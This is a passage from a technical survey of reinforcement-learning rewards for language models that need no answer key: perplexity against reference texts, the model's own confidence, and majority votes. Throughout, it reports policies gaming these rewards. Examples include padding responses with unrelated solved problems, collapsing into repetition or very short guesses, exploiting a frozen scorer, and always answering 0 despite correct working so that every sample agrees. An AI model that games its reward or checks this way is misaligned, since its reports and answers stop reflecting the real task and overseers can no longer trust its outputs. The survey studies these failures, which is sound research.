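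The researchers raised the story score to 64.4 percent by changing the target. The policy wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reward measured how predictable the story made a text based on the writing criteria. Human annotators also preferred these stories on every criterion. The new target describes the qualities of a good story rather than reproducing one author's wording, but a policy might still raise the reward by echoing the criteria in the story.

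NOVER scored lower than fine-tuning (23.4 percent against 29.7) on questions about what a character thinks of a conversation they missed. The correct answer is that the character doesn't know. The researchers explain that the base model seldom considers this possibility, so training has few good attempts to reinforce.

### A frozen or an updated scorer

NOVER's scorer is a slowly updated copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, its parameters move a tenth of the way toward the policy's current ones. The starting parameters therefore have a weight of 35 percent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000.

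The researchers updated the scorer because training without updates failed in two ways. Sometimes the reasoning grew into long, garbled text, and sometimes it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question, much like the vanishing chain of thought on long answers. They attribute both failures to a scorer that no longer matched the policy. Updating it helped a great deal, but the reasoning still occasionally grew extremely long. Training remained stable, for over 200,000 steps, only when they combined the updates with the efficiency reward and the format condition.

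This evidence comes from response lengths rather than a comparison of writing quality. The divisor $N$ may also have contributed to the explosions, since it favours longer responses with either kind of scorer.

The sensible default is to score reasoning with the model that will use it. A frozen scorer therefore makes more sense in VR-CLI, where the scorer also writes the chapter and the plan only has to help that model. In NOVER the policy writes the answer, so a frozen scorer would measure what would have helped an earlier version of the policy.

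Frozen and updated scorers carry different risks. Over a whole training run, a policy can learn to exploit a frozen scorer's quirks, and VR-CLI's generic advice appeared with a frozen scorer. An updated scorer could learn to recognise phrases that are useful only to the policy and its copies. Ranking prevents a simpler problem, because no response gains reward if an update makes the reference equally more predictable after every response.

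### OPERA: rewarding useful reflection

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, wanted to avoid using a language model as the judge during training, because such judges tend to favour their own style and are sensitive to the order of the responses. Their reward for writing tasks has two parts:

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{rank}}+0.7\tanh(k/2)$$

$R_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of the other 15 responses in the group that make the reference text less probable than this response does. The reference text comes after both the reasoning and the policy's final response, so the final response affects the score, unlike in NOVER.

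To find $k$, the method splits the reasoning into steps and computes the reference's log-probability after each one. It counts the steps that contain a reflection phrase such as "wait" or "but" and raise that log-probability by any amount. The tanh function limits the benefit of adding more such steps. Before weighting, the term is 0.46 for one step, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four.

Jiang and colleagues use the model's own log-probabilities but do not say whether these come from the current policy or a frozen copy. The choice probably mattered little, since reinforcement learning lasted only 26 steps.

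Before that, they fine-tuned the model on 20,000 reasoning traces from a larger model. At each reflection phrase, the larger model proposed several continuations and a program kept the one with the lowest perplexity. The fine-tuned model scored 71.9 on Creative Writing V3, a writing benchmark. It scored 67.8 without this selection and 65.8 when a language model chose the continuations. Plain perplexity was therefore useful for selecting among samples, where no policy was being trained that could learn to exploit it.

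The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o judged the two HelloBench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 judged Creative Writing V3, and Claude 3.7 judged WritingBench.

| Training | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| OPERA's reward without fine-tuning | 35.4 | 36.1 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
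| Fine-tuning only | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then OPERA's reward | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then ranking only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reflection only | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |

Jiang and colleagues retrained DeepWriter-8B, an open writing model, from its public data. The full method beat both this model, which scored 62.2 on Creative Writing V3 and 73.7 on WritingBench, and GPT-4o, which scored 61.8 and 66.2. But most of the gain on Creative Writing V3 came from fine-tuning, and the reward added only one point. The reward's largest gain was 7.8 points on HelloBench's generation task, where the reported standard deviations are around 10.

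Jiang and colleagues say that training without the fine-tuning stage leads to a "performance collapse", which they attribute to poor early samples and to the model forgetting what it had learned. The scores are well below those of the full method, but they are close to the untrained model's and slightly higher on two of the four tasks, so the reward mostly failed to improve the model rather than making it much worse.

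### Does a target text prevent babbling?

Jiang and colleagues argue that the policy "cannot simply babble", because the ranking penalises reasoning that doesn't make the reference more probable. This argument largely holds for fluent text unrelated to the reference. Such text could score well under a reward for the policy's own confidence, but it wouldn't reliably make a particular story more predictable.

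A reward based on a target text can also be harder to exploit than a judge's score. *NOVER* reports that a policy trained with a lenient language model as the judge learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted. That policy scored 3.8 percent on a set of general questions, compared with 36.6 percent for the policy trained with NOVER.

OPERA only ranks responses relative to each other, however, so if all 16 are gibberish, one still ranks first and the average ranking reward is still 0.5.

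The reflection reward is easier to exploit because it counts increases in the reference's log-probability and ignores decreases. Suppose the log-probability twice falls from −900 to −910 and recovers, and each step that raises it contains a "wait". There is no net gain, but $k$ is 2 and the policy earns 0.53. Eight meaningless reflections would earn about 0.67 if random fluctuation made half of them count, while moving from last to first in the ranking adds only 0.3. The ablation is consistent with this weakness, since the Creative Writing V3 score with the reflection reward alone fell below that of fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues suspect superficial overthinking.

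Even when reasoning makes the target more predictable, it may do so through style. In a 1,000-token reference story, for example, a plan that correctly anticipates a plot twist might raise the log-probability of 30 tokens by 0.5 each, for a total of 15. A decision to write in short, first-person sentences might raise the log-probability of every token by 0.02, for a total of 20, and so rank higher. VR-CLI is less exposed to this problem because the scorer's context includes the author's previous chapter, which already shows the style. In all three systems, a plot that differs from the reference is likely to score poorly, however good it is.

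Jiang and colleagues compared the ranking with GPT-4o's judgments of eight responses to each of 50 writing prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.58. This agreement is useful, but GPT-4o may also favor conventional wording, and the comparison doesn't measure factual accuracy.

An example in *NOVER* shows that a perplexity reward can fail to penalise factual errors. The question asks how the body eliminates excess cholesterol, and the reference answer says that it does so through "the gastrohepatic cycle". One response opens with nearly the same sentence and has an adjusted perplexity of 1.41. It then wrongly states that cholesterol is converted into bile acids in the small intestine and that the liver turns them back into cholesterol. The other response correctly states that the liver makes the bile acids and the body excretes them, but it gets the effect of fibre wrong. Its adjusted perplexity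 is 1.52, so it ranks lower. The researchers present the first response as clearly better, including on physiological mechanisms.

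## Rewarding the model's own confidence

Confidence rewards score a response only by how certain the policy was while writing it, so unlike rewards based on a reference text, they are not tied even loosely to anything outside the model. Training on them often raises accuracy at first, sometimes as fast as training on known answers. With longer training, accuracy usually falls again, and responses become very short or very repetitive.

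### What counts as confidence

In the table, $p_t$ is the policy's probability distribution for the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response $y$. $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\parallel p_t)$ | Intuitor |
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | RENT, EM-RL |
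| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | EM-RL |
| Raw probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | RLSC |

Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), and Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues introduced RENT in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025). Agarwal and colleagues introduced EM-RL, and *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes their work as the first study of entropy minimisation in the later training of language models.

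He et al. call the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy", but it is minus the logarithm of perplexity. Experiments on "trajectory-level entropy" therefore test a perplexity reward.

Self-certainty is the least familiar of the four. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\parallel p)=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big)$$

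Every token in the vocabulary has the same weight in this sum, so self-certainty depends mostly on how low a probability the model gives to the thousands of tokens that don't fit, and very little on whether it concentrates probability on one of the few that do. Two invented distributions over four tokens show the difference.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
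| 0.60, 0.3998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.67 | 3.58 |

By entropy, the first distribution is the more confident. By self-certainty it is the second, although two tokens are still in contention.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues argue that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, so a policy that learns to write reasoning it is confident in should reason better. A confidence reward also scores every token, so it provides a training signal even when all the answers in a group are wrong. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare training with this reward to a student taking an exam, who has no answer key and revises an answer until it seems right.

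The first results were encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass (about 59 steps) through the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They tested it on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 of the MATH test problems) and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correctness, 10 steps | 75.8% | 59.6% | – |
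| Self-certainty, 10 steps | 81.1% | 61.8% | – |
| Correctness, full run | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Self-certainty, full run | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty was ahead after ten steps, but it produced no further improvement in mathematics, and both scores were slightly lower at the end of the run. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on the programming result, since the model had trained only on mathematics. The programming result depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model. The LiveCodeBench score was 15.3 percent with a penalty weight of 0.005 but 8.1 percent without the penalty, which is below the original model's score.

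Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six models with the token-entropy reward. For four of their five benchmarks, they trained on the test questions, without the answers. Models often lose marks for correct answers in the wrong format, so the researchers also trained each model with a reward for format alone. The entropy reward did better in 25 of 30 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82.3 percent on MATH500 with the entropy reward, 77.4 percent with the format reward, and 76.2 percent before training.

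GSM8K was the only benchmark with separate training questions, and on it the entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of the six models. Most of these models already scored above 85 percent on GSM8K, so they had little room to improve. Still, the evidence that the improvement carries over to new questions is weaker than the overall count suggests.

### Short answers and repetition

In longer runs, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each of the four confidence rewards and with a majority-vote reward, after tuning the settings for each separately. Raw probability led to very short answers, while token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. With self-certainty and majority vote, accuracy declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

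An invented example shows why the formulas favour different lengths. A 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5. A policy could append 400 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with a log-probability of −0.01 because the repetition is predictable. It could also skip the reasoning and write a five-token guess, with a log-probability of −1 per token.

| Response | Tokens | Raw probability | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
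|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | −0.50 | 1.65 |
| Solution and repeated phrase | 500 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | −0.11 | 1.11 |
| Guess | 5 | 0.007 | −1.00 | 2.72 |

Raw probability is highest for the guess, by about twenty orders of magnitude, and average log-probability is highest for the repetition. A reward for low token entropy would also favor the repetition, because the next token in a loop is nearly certain and the entropy at each position is close to zero. None of these three measures depends on whether the answer is right.

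The constant in GRPO's denominator makes raw probability favor short responses even more. If the constant is one millionth, the rewards of ordinary solutions are far smaller than it, so their advantages are all close to zero. A response needs a total log-probability above about −14 to get a sizeable advantage. At −0.5 per token, that means fewer than 28 tokens, so the policy learns almost entirely from its shortest responses.

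The slower decline under self-certainty fits its formula, which adds very little reward for choosing more decisively among plausible tokens once the model has ruled out the implausible ones. He and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they also found that self-certainty improved accuracy less than the other rewards did, so part of its stability comes from changing the model less. The majority-vote reward depends only on final answers, so neither brevity nor repetition raises it directly.

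Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures in other models. Rewarding the total log-probability made Qwen2.5-3B's responses much shorter and less accurate, while averaging it over tokens made Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses too long. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating a single character whatever the question. This model had often repeated itself before training, so the reward could reinforce repetition from the start.

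These failures have precedents in text generation. In machine translation, an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty translation, because each added word contributes a negative log-probability to the total, and an empty translation includes only the end token. Holtzman and colleagues described the repetitive loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason to expect trouble from entropy rewards. Those problems came from searching for probable text with a fixed model. Training on a confidence reward changes the model, so even ordinary sampling can then produce such text.

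He et al. also used the perplexity reward, in the form of average log-probability, to train a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems. In 22 cases, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. This pattern is called *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on what the model already preferred.

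### The same rewards on code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested confidence rewards on programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 6,753 problems. They replaced raw probability with the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and kept the other three rewards. The baseline was GRPO with a correctness reward based on running the code against tests.

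| At step 100 | Confidence rewards | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (about 7,300 tokens at step 10) | 731–1,049 tokens | about 5,300 tokens |
| Repetition ratio (0.001 at the start) | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |
| Minus average log-probability (1.05 at the start) | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |

The last row corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.9 to between 1.1 and 1.2. The policies had become much better at producing text to which they assigned high probability, without a matching improvement in programming. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked early, at 16.6 percent after 30 steps with the token-entropy reward, and then levelled off or fell. With self-certainty, it fell to 9.3 percent by step 200, while the correctness reward had reached 15.4 percent by step 100.

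When Jin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens in training, the model scored 15.2 percent on LiveCodeBench with a random reward unrelated to the response, 14.5 percent with the best confidence reward, and 18.5 percent with the correctness reward. Since the confidence reward did worse than the random one, the model was clearly not learning to program from it. Random rewards don't always do so well, however. Zhao and colleagues found that they severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B.

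Qwen3-4B was an exception. After training on self-certainty, it solved 41.5 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 34.6 percent after training on correctness. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but the rewards failed on a 7-billion-parameter model, so size can't be the whole explanation. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two versions of Qwen3-4B scored almost the same, 26.3 and 26.5 percent.

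### Why responses grow in one study and shrink in another

Rewards based on average log-probability or token entropy can lengthen or shorten responses, depending on what the model writes before training. Average log-probability rises when the model adds text that is more predictable than the rest of the response, or cuts text that is less predictable.

Jin and colleagues' model began with about 7,300 tokens per response, close to the limit of 8,192, and most of them were exploratory reasoning, which is hard to predict. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher entropy at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where a model checks its own work. Suppose a response has 7,000 tokens of reasoning at −1.08 each and 300 tokens of code at −0.30 each, for an average of −1.05. Dropping the reasoning raises the average to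 −0.30, so the policy is rewarded for skipping reasoning that the problem needed.

Replacing the reasoning with a repetitive loop at −0.01 per token would raise the average further, to about −0.02. But GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. A model that seldom repeats itself often samples shorter reasoning and rarely samples long loops, so training would reinforce the shorter reasoning first.

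Some of Jin and colleagues' runs may have gone through both stages, with responses first shrinking and then filling up with repetition. At step 100, responses were short under every confidence reward. In the appendix, runs with three of the same rewards and the same number of samples end with responses near the 8,192-token limit by steps 150 to 170. These are probably the same runs, because the accuracy peaks given for token entropy and average log-probability match. Jin and colleagues link the long responses to their use of 16 samples per question, because runs with 8 or 12 samples ended with short responses. But at least some of those smaller runs stopped after 70 or 80 steps, so they may have ended before the second stage.

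### Combining confidence with correctness

Jin and colleagues tried confidence rewards as preparation for correctness training. They took models from several points in confidence training and trained them for 40 more steps using GRPO with a correctness reward. The self-certainty model from step 50 reached 15.1 percent accuracy, about the same as the 15.4 percent from training on correctness throughout, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0 percent. Token entropy did less damage, and even its step-105 model recovered to 14.8 percent. Early confidence training needs no test cases and did little harm, but it brought no significant gain in accuracy.

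In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues got a better result from the same sequence. One pass with self-certainty as the reward, followed by one with correctness, gave 67.2 percent on MATH500, against 64.4 percent for two passes with correctness. With 500 test problems, that gap is less than one standard error.

Zhao and colleagues also combined the two signals, giving equal weight to the advantage from self-certainty and the advantage from correctness. Accuracy was 81.7 percent on GSM8K and 63.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 83.6 and 63.6 percent for correctness alone. Han and colleagues found a small gain from adding plain perplexity to a correctness reward, but they gave it a much lower weight and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues standardised each signal before combining them, so when every answer in a group was wrong, confidence alone determined the update,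 at half its full size.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of correct and wrong responses on MATH500 and found the clearest separation in the model they had trained on self-certainty. On LiveCodeBench, Jin and colleagues found that training on confidence raised confidence in correct and wrong programs alike, and that separation was better in the model trained on correctness. Timing may explain the disagreement, since Jin and colleagues measured at step 105, after the responses had collapsed, while Zhao and colleagues' main runs were shorter and their accuracy had held up.

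Both comparisons pool responses to many questions, which can make confidence look more useful than it is. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on an easy question and 10 percent of the time on a hard one. It is always more confident on the easy question, but on each question it is equally confident in its correct and wrong responses. In the pooled responses, confidence would distinguish correct from wrong with a ROC-AUC of 0.90. But GRPO compares responses to the same question, where the ROC-AUC would be 0.50 and confidence would be useless as a reward.

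Prabhudesai and colleagues divided responses into parts and found that confidence near the end correlated with accuracy more strongly than confidence near the beginning. Confidence in the final answer's tokens alone was a poor guide to accuracy, probably because a model that has written "60 − 20 = 40" will be nearly certain that the answer is 40, even if that was the wrong calculation. The researchers acknowledge that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically".

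Training can leave out the questions where the model's confidence is least trustworthy. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a method that groups a model's answers by meaning and discards questions where the entropy across groups is very high, which suggests that the model is guessing, or very low. This filter misses questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, if its answers vary just enough to keep the entropy above the lower limit.

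### A frozen or an updated judge of confidence

The probabilities can come from the policy as it changes or from a frozen copy of the original model. Zhao and colleagues compared the two. With the frozen copy, the policy began to exploit the reward at around step 100 by adding a second, already solved problem after its answer. Response length rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the probabilities came from the changing policy.

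The policy can raise its self-certainty by adding easy text because the score is an average over tokens. If a 300-token solution has a self-certainty of 20, and the policy adds 300 tokens of familiar mathematics at 26, the whole response scores 23. The score does not depend on whether the added text answers the question.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their experiments with larger models contradict that. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes went on to solve an unrelated problem, and under the original settings this behavior became more pronounced as training progressed. To stop it, they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and took more samples per question. Updating the scorer may weaken the incentive for this behavior, but it doesn't remove it.

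### What the drift penalty contributes

The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model already contains a likelihood reward. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the penalty is a KL divergence with weight $\beta$, and it splits into two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)\big]+\beta\,H(\pi)$$

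The first term rewards text that the reference model finds probable, and the second rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. A perplexity reward keeps something like the first term and omits the second. For example, suppose a question has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference model.

| Policy's probabilities | Likelihood term | Entropy term | Sum |
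|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

If the only reward is likelihood under the reference model, the best policy always writes the most probable response. Adding the entropy term makes the best policy match the reference model instead. A likelihood term added to a correctness reward therefore pushes harder towards the single most probable text than the drift penalty does.

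When the policy scores its own text, the push is even stronger. The average of $\log\pi(y\mid q)$ over the policy's own responses is $-H(\pi)$, so rewarding it with weight $w$ penalises entropy. Adding a drift penalty with weight $\beta$ makes the total weight on entropy $\beta-w$, which is negative whenever $w$ is larger than $\beta$. In practice the two weights aren't directly comparable, because averaging over tokens and dividing by the standard deviation change the effective size of $w$. But drift penalties are usually small. He and colleagues found that a drift penalty weight of 0.005 prevented collapse only when the reward was self-certainty. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the same weight generally slowed the loss of entropy but didn't stop the decline in accuracy.

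### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Some researchers do the reverse and favour uncertain tokens, to keep the policy from settling on one approach too early. The traditional way is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Cheng and colleagues instead adjust the advantage $A$ of each token according to the entropy $H_t$ at its position:

$$A'_t=A+\min\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A|}{2}\Big)$$

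They set $\alpha$ to 0.4 for GRPO. In the group of four responses to Henry's question, the correct one had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. At a token with an entropy of 1.2, the advantages become +2.21 and −0.29, so training reinforces the uncertain steps in a correct response more strongly and discourages those in a wrong response half as much.

Because the term is capped at half the advantage, it can't turn a penalty into a reward. The cap also makes the term zero in groups where the responses are all right or all wrong, so it can't dominate the update there.

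Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics. The table gives accuracy for a single attempt, followed by the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts on AIME and in 16 on MATH500.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% / 50.0% | 5.2% / 66.7% | 54.4% / 88.8% |
| GRPO | 10.7% / 50.0% | 11.9% / 46.7% | 55.3% / 65.4% |
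| GRPO + ordinary entropy bonus | 9.3% / 50.0% | 16.0% / 50.0% | 57.4% / 70.4% |
| GRPO + entropy in the advantage | 11.8% / 53.3% | 12.6% / 56.7% | 58.5% / 74.0% |

After GRPO, the model solved fewer AIME 2024 and MATH500 problems when given many attempts at each than it had before training. The new entropy term recovered part of that loss, but the gains for a single attempt are small. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is three problems. The ordinary entropy bonus did better for single attempts on AIME 2024, but it made entropy jump late in training, which suggests instability. On a mathematics-specialised version of the model, the new term raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 points.

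The uncertainty bonus didn't make the policy more uncertain overall. At step 2,000, average entropy was 0.17 with the bonus and 0.34 without it. Reinforcing an uncertain token in a correct response makes that token more probable, which reduces both the uncertainty there and the bonus. Responses became longer and contained more checking, but didn't become more repetitive. A reward for certainty would penalise uncertain steps from the start, before the policy had learned which of them lead to correct answers.

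Perplexity can be used similarly when training a model to judge solutions. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, found that language models tend to judge a solution correct when its perplexity is low. They changed GRPO to encourage the policy to explore verdicts that go against this tendency, judging some low-perplexity solutions wrong and some high-perplexity ones correct. They report better critiques on their own benchmark and on existing ones.

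## Rewarding agreement with the majority of samples

Majority-vote rewards replace the answer key with the policy's own most frequent answer. In the comparison by He and colleagues, performance declined more slowly with these rewards than with most confidence rewards, and training on them has sometimes raised accuracy almost as much as training on true answers. But a policy can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, and models in three experiments ended up doing this or something close to it.

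### From votes to rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test set without using the answers, an approach they call test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, one training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most frequent one.
3. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
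4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 responses.

A question's label can change during training because it is the majority answer among new samples from the updated policy each time the question comes up. The table shows average accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% to 15.8% | 32.7% to 73.0% | 24.9% to 26.1% |
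| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% to 10.0% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% to 46.7% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

Some of the gain on MATH-500 probably comes from the model learning to finish its responses and state an answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems and 22.3 percent of the hardest, so difficulty hardly affected accuracy. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, which suggests that many were cut off. After training on those problems, responses averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2 percent. Rewarding agreement with the majority can encourage this change because a response without an answer can't match the majority.

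The trained model can also become more accurate than the majority vote that first supervised it. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on AMC, another set of competition problems, its single responses were over 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model's majority answers. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose almost as fast as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true test answers.

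In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on larger training sets and tested on other problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its accuracy on recent competition problems. When the training problems came from MATH or older AIME papers, its best accuracy was about the same as when it trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply.

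### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, majority-vote training drives the policy to give each question's initial majority answer every time. Let $p$ be the current probability of that answer and $\beta$ the weight of the drift penalty. If training held the vote fixed and fully optimised the reward minus the penalty, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

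Each full update therefore multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the majority answer starts at 40 percent, its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three updates. The table also includes a minority answer that starts at 20 percent.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Minority answer | Chance that 16 samples include the minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
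| 0 | 40% | 20% | 97% |
| 1 | 64% | 12% | 87% |
| 2 | 83% | 6% | 60% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% | 31% |

The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. The policy becomes reliable if the majority is right, but a correct minority answer soon disappears from most groups of samples. After that, even a correctness reward would rarely have a correct sample to reinforce. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists this loss of the correct answer among the known failures of training without labels.

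The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update raises its probability by more than a vanishing amount. He and colleagues tested both assumptions on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per step. Each majority answer kept its lead, growing from between 7 and 15 percent of the samples to at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. Votes are much noisier with the 8 samples they normally used. If a policy gives one answer 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent, the less likely answer wins outright in 26 percent of 8-sample votes. On close questions, chance in the early steps may therefore determine which answer becomes dominant.

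Real training takes only a partial step before each new vote, which slows the process without changing the end result. A stronger objection is that the derivation measures drift from the latest policy at every update. If the penalty instead measured drift from a fixed copy of the original model, the majority answer in the example would settle at 64 percent. In practice, a fixed reference offers little protection because the penalty's weight is usually far below 1. Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001, and at that weight a single full update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1000}$.

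The theorem also treats each question separately. If every question kept its initial majority answer, final accuracy would equal the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Zuo and colleagues' models did better than that, so some majorities must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. This transfer can also spread a faulty way of answering.

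### Always answering 0

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024 using 32 responses per problem. Early on, training on majority-vote answers produced about the same accuracy as training on true answers. Later, agreement among the training samples kept rising while accuracy on AIME 2024 and two other competition sets fell. Tuning delayed the fall, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

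In a harsher test, they collected one batch of responses and votes for 1,024 problems and used it for 1,024 updates. Agreement reached 100 percent, and accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero. Reusing the same responses for so many updates may have caused part of the drop, but the run shows that full agreement does not guarantee even partial accuracy.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) prints two responses that show the hack most clearly, both from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculates that this takes 0.2 moles, or 68.4 grams, of sucrose, but gives 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional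 to its speed. The model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$, but again answers 0. Both responses received the full reward because every other sample also answered 0.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, found the same behaviour in a mathematics problem about the fraction

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3}}}=\frac{109}{33}$$

The question asks for the sum of the numerator and the denominator. The model trained on majority votes reduces the fraction correctly, adds 109 and 33 to get 142, and then writes that the value is 0.

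In these examples the policy can still solve the problem, but its final answer no longer depends on the solution. Always giving the same answer produces more agreement than answering from the reasoning, which sometimes leads to different answers. The reasoning can also decay, because the vote counts only final answers. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model produced an almost random string of tokens before its fixed answer.

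None of these researchers traced how the habit begins, but the way GRPO calculates advantages could explain it. Suppose 16 responses to a hard question have scattered answers, and the answer 0 wins the vote with only three responses. Each of those three gets an advantage of +2.08, whereas each winning response gets only +0.38 when 14 of the 16 agree. GRPO therefore reinforces each winning response most when the winning answer has the fewest votes, even though such answers are the least likely to be right. An answer that the model often falls back on could win several such votes, become more common on other questions and then win votes there as well.

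Once every sample answers 0, all the advantages are zero, so the vote can't correct the habit.

How soon a model collapses depends heavily on its earlier training. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with 1,024 training problems, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains under majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. A diagnostic test by He and colleagues measures this variation by counting the steps until fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match those that true answers would give. Seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps under deliberately aggressive settings. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

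### Fewer or easier questions

The simplest remedy is to train on very few problems. He and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 32 to 16,384 problems and ran each setting for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the three smallest settings with different random seeds gave the same result.

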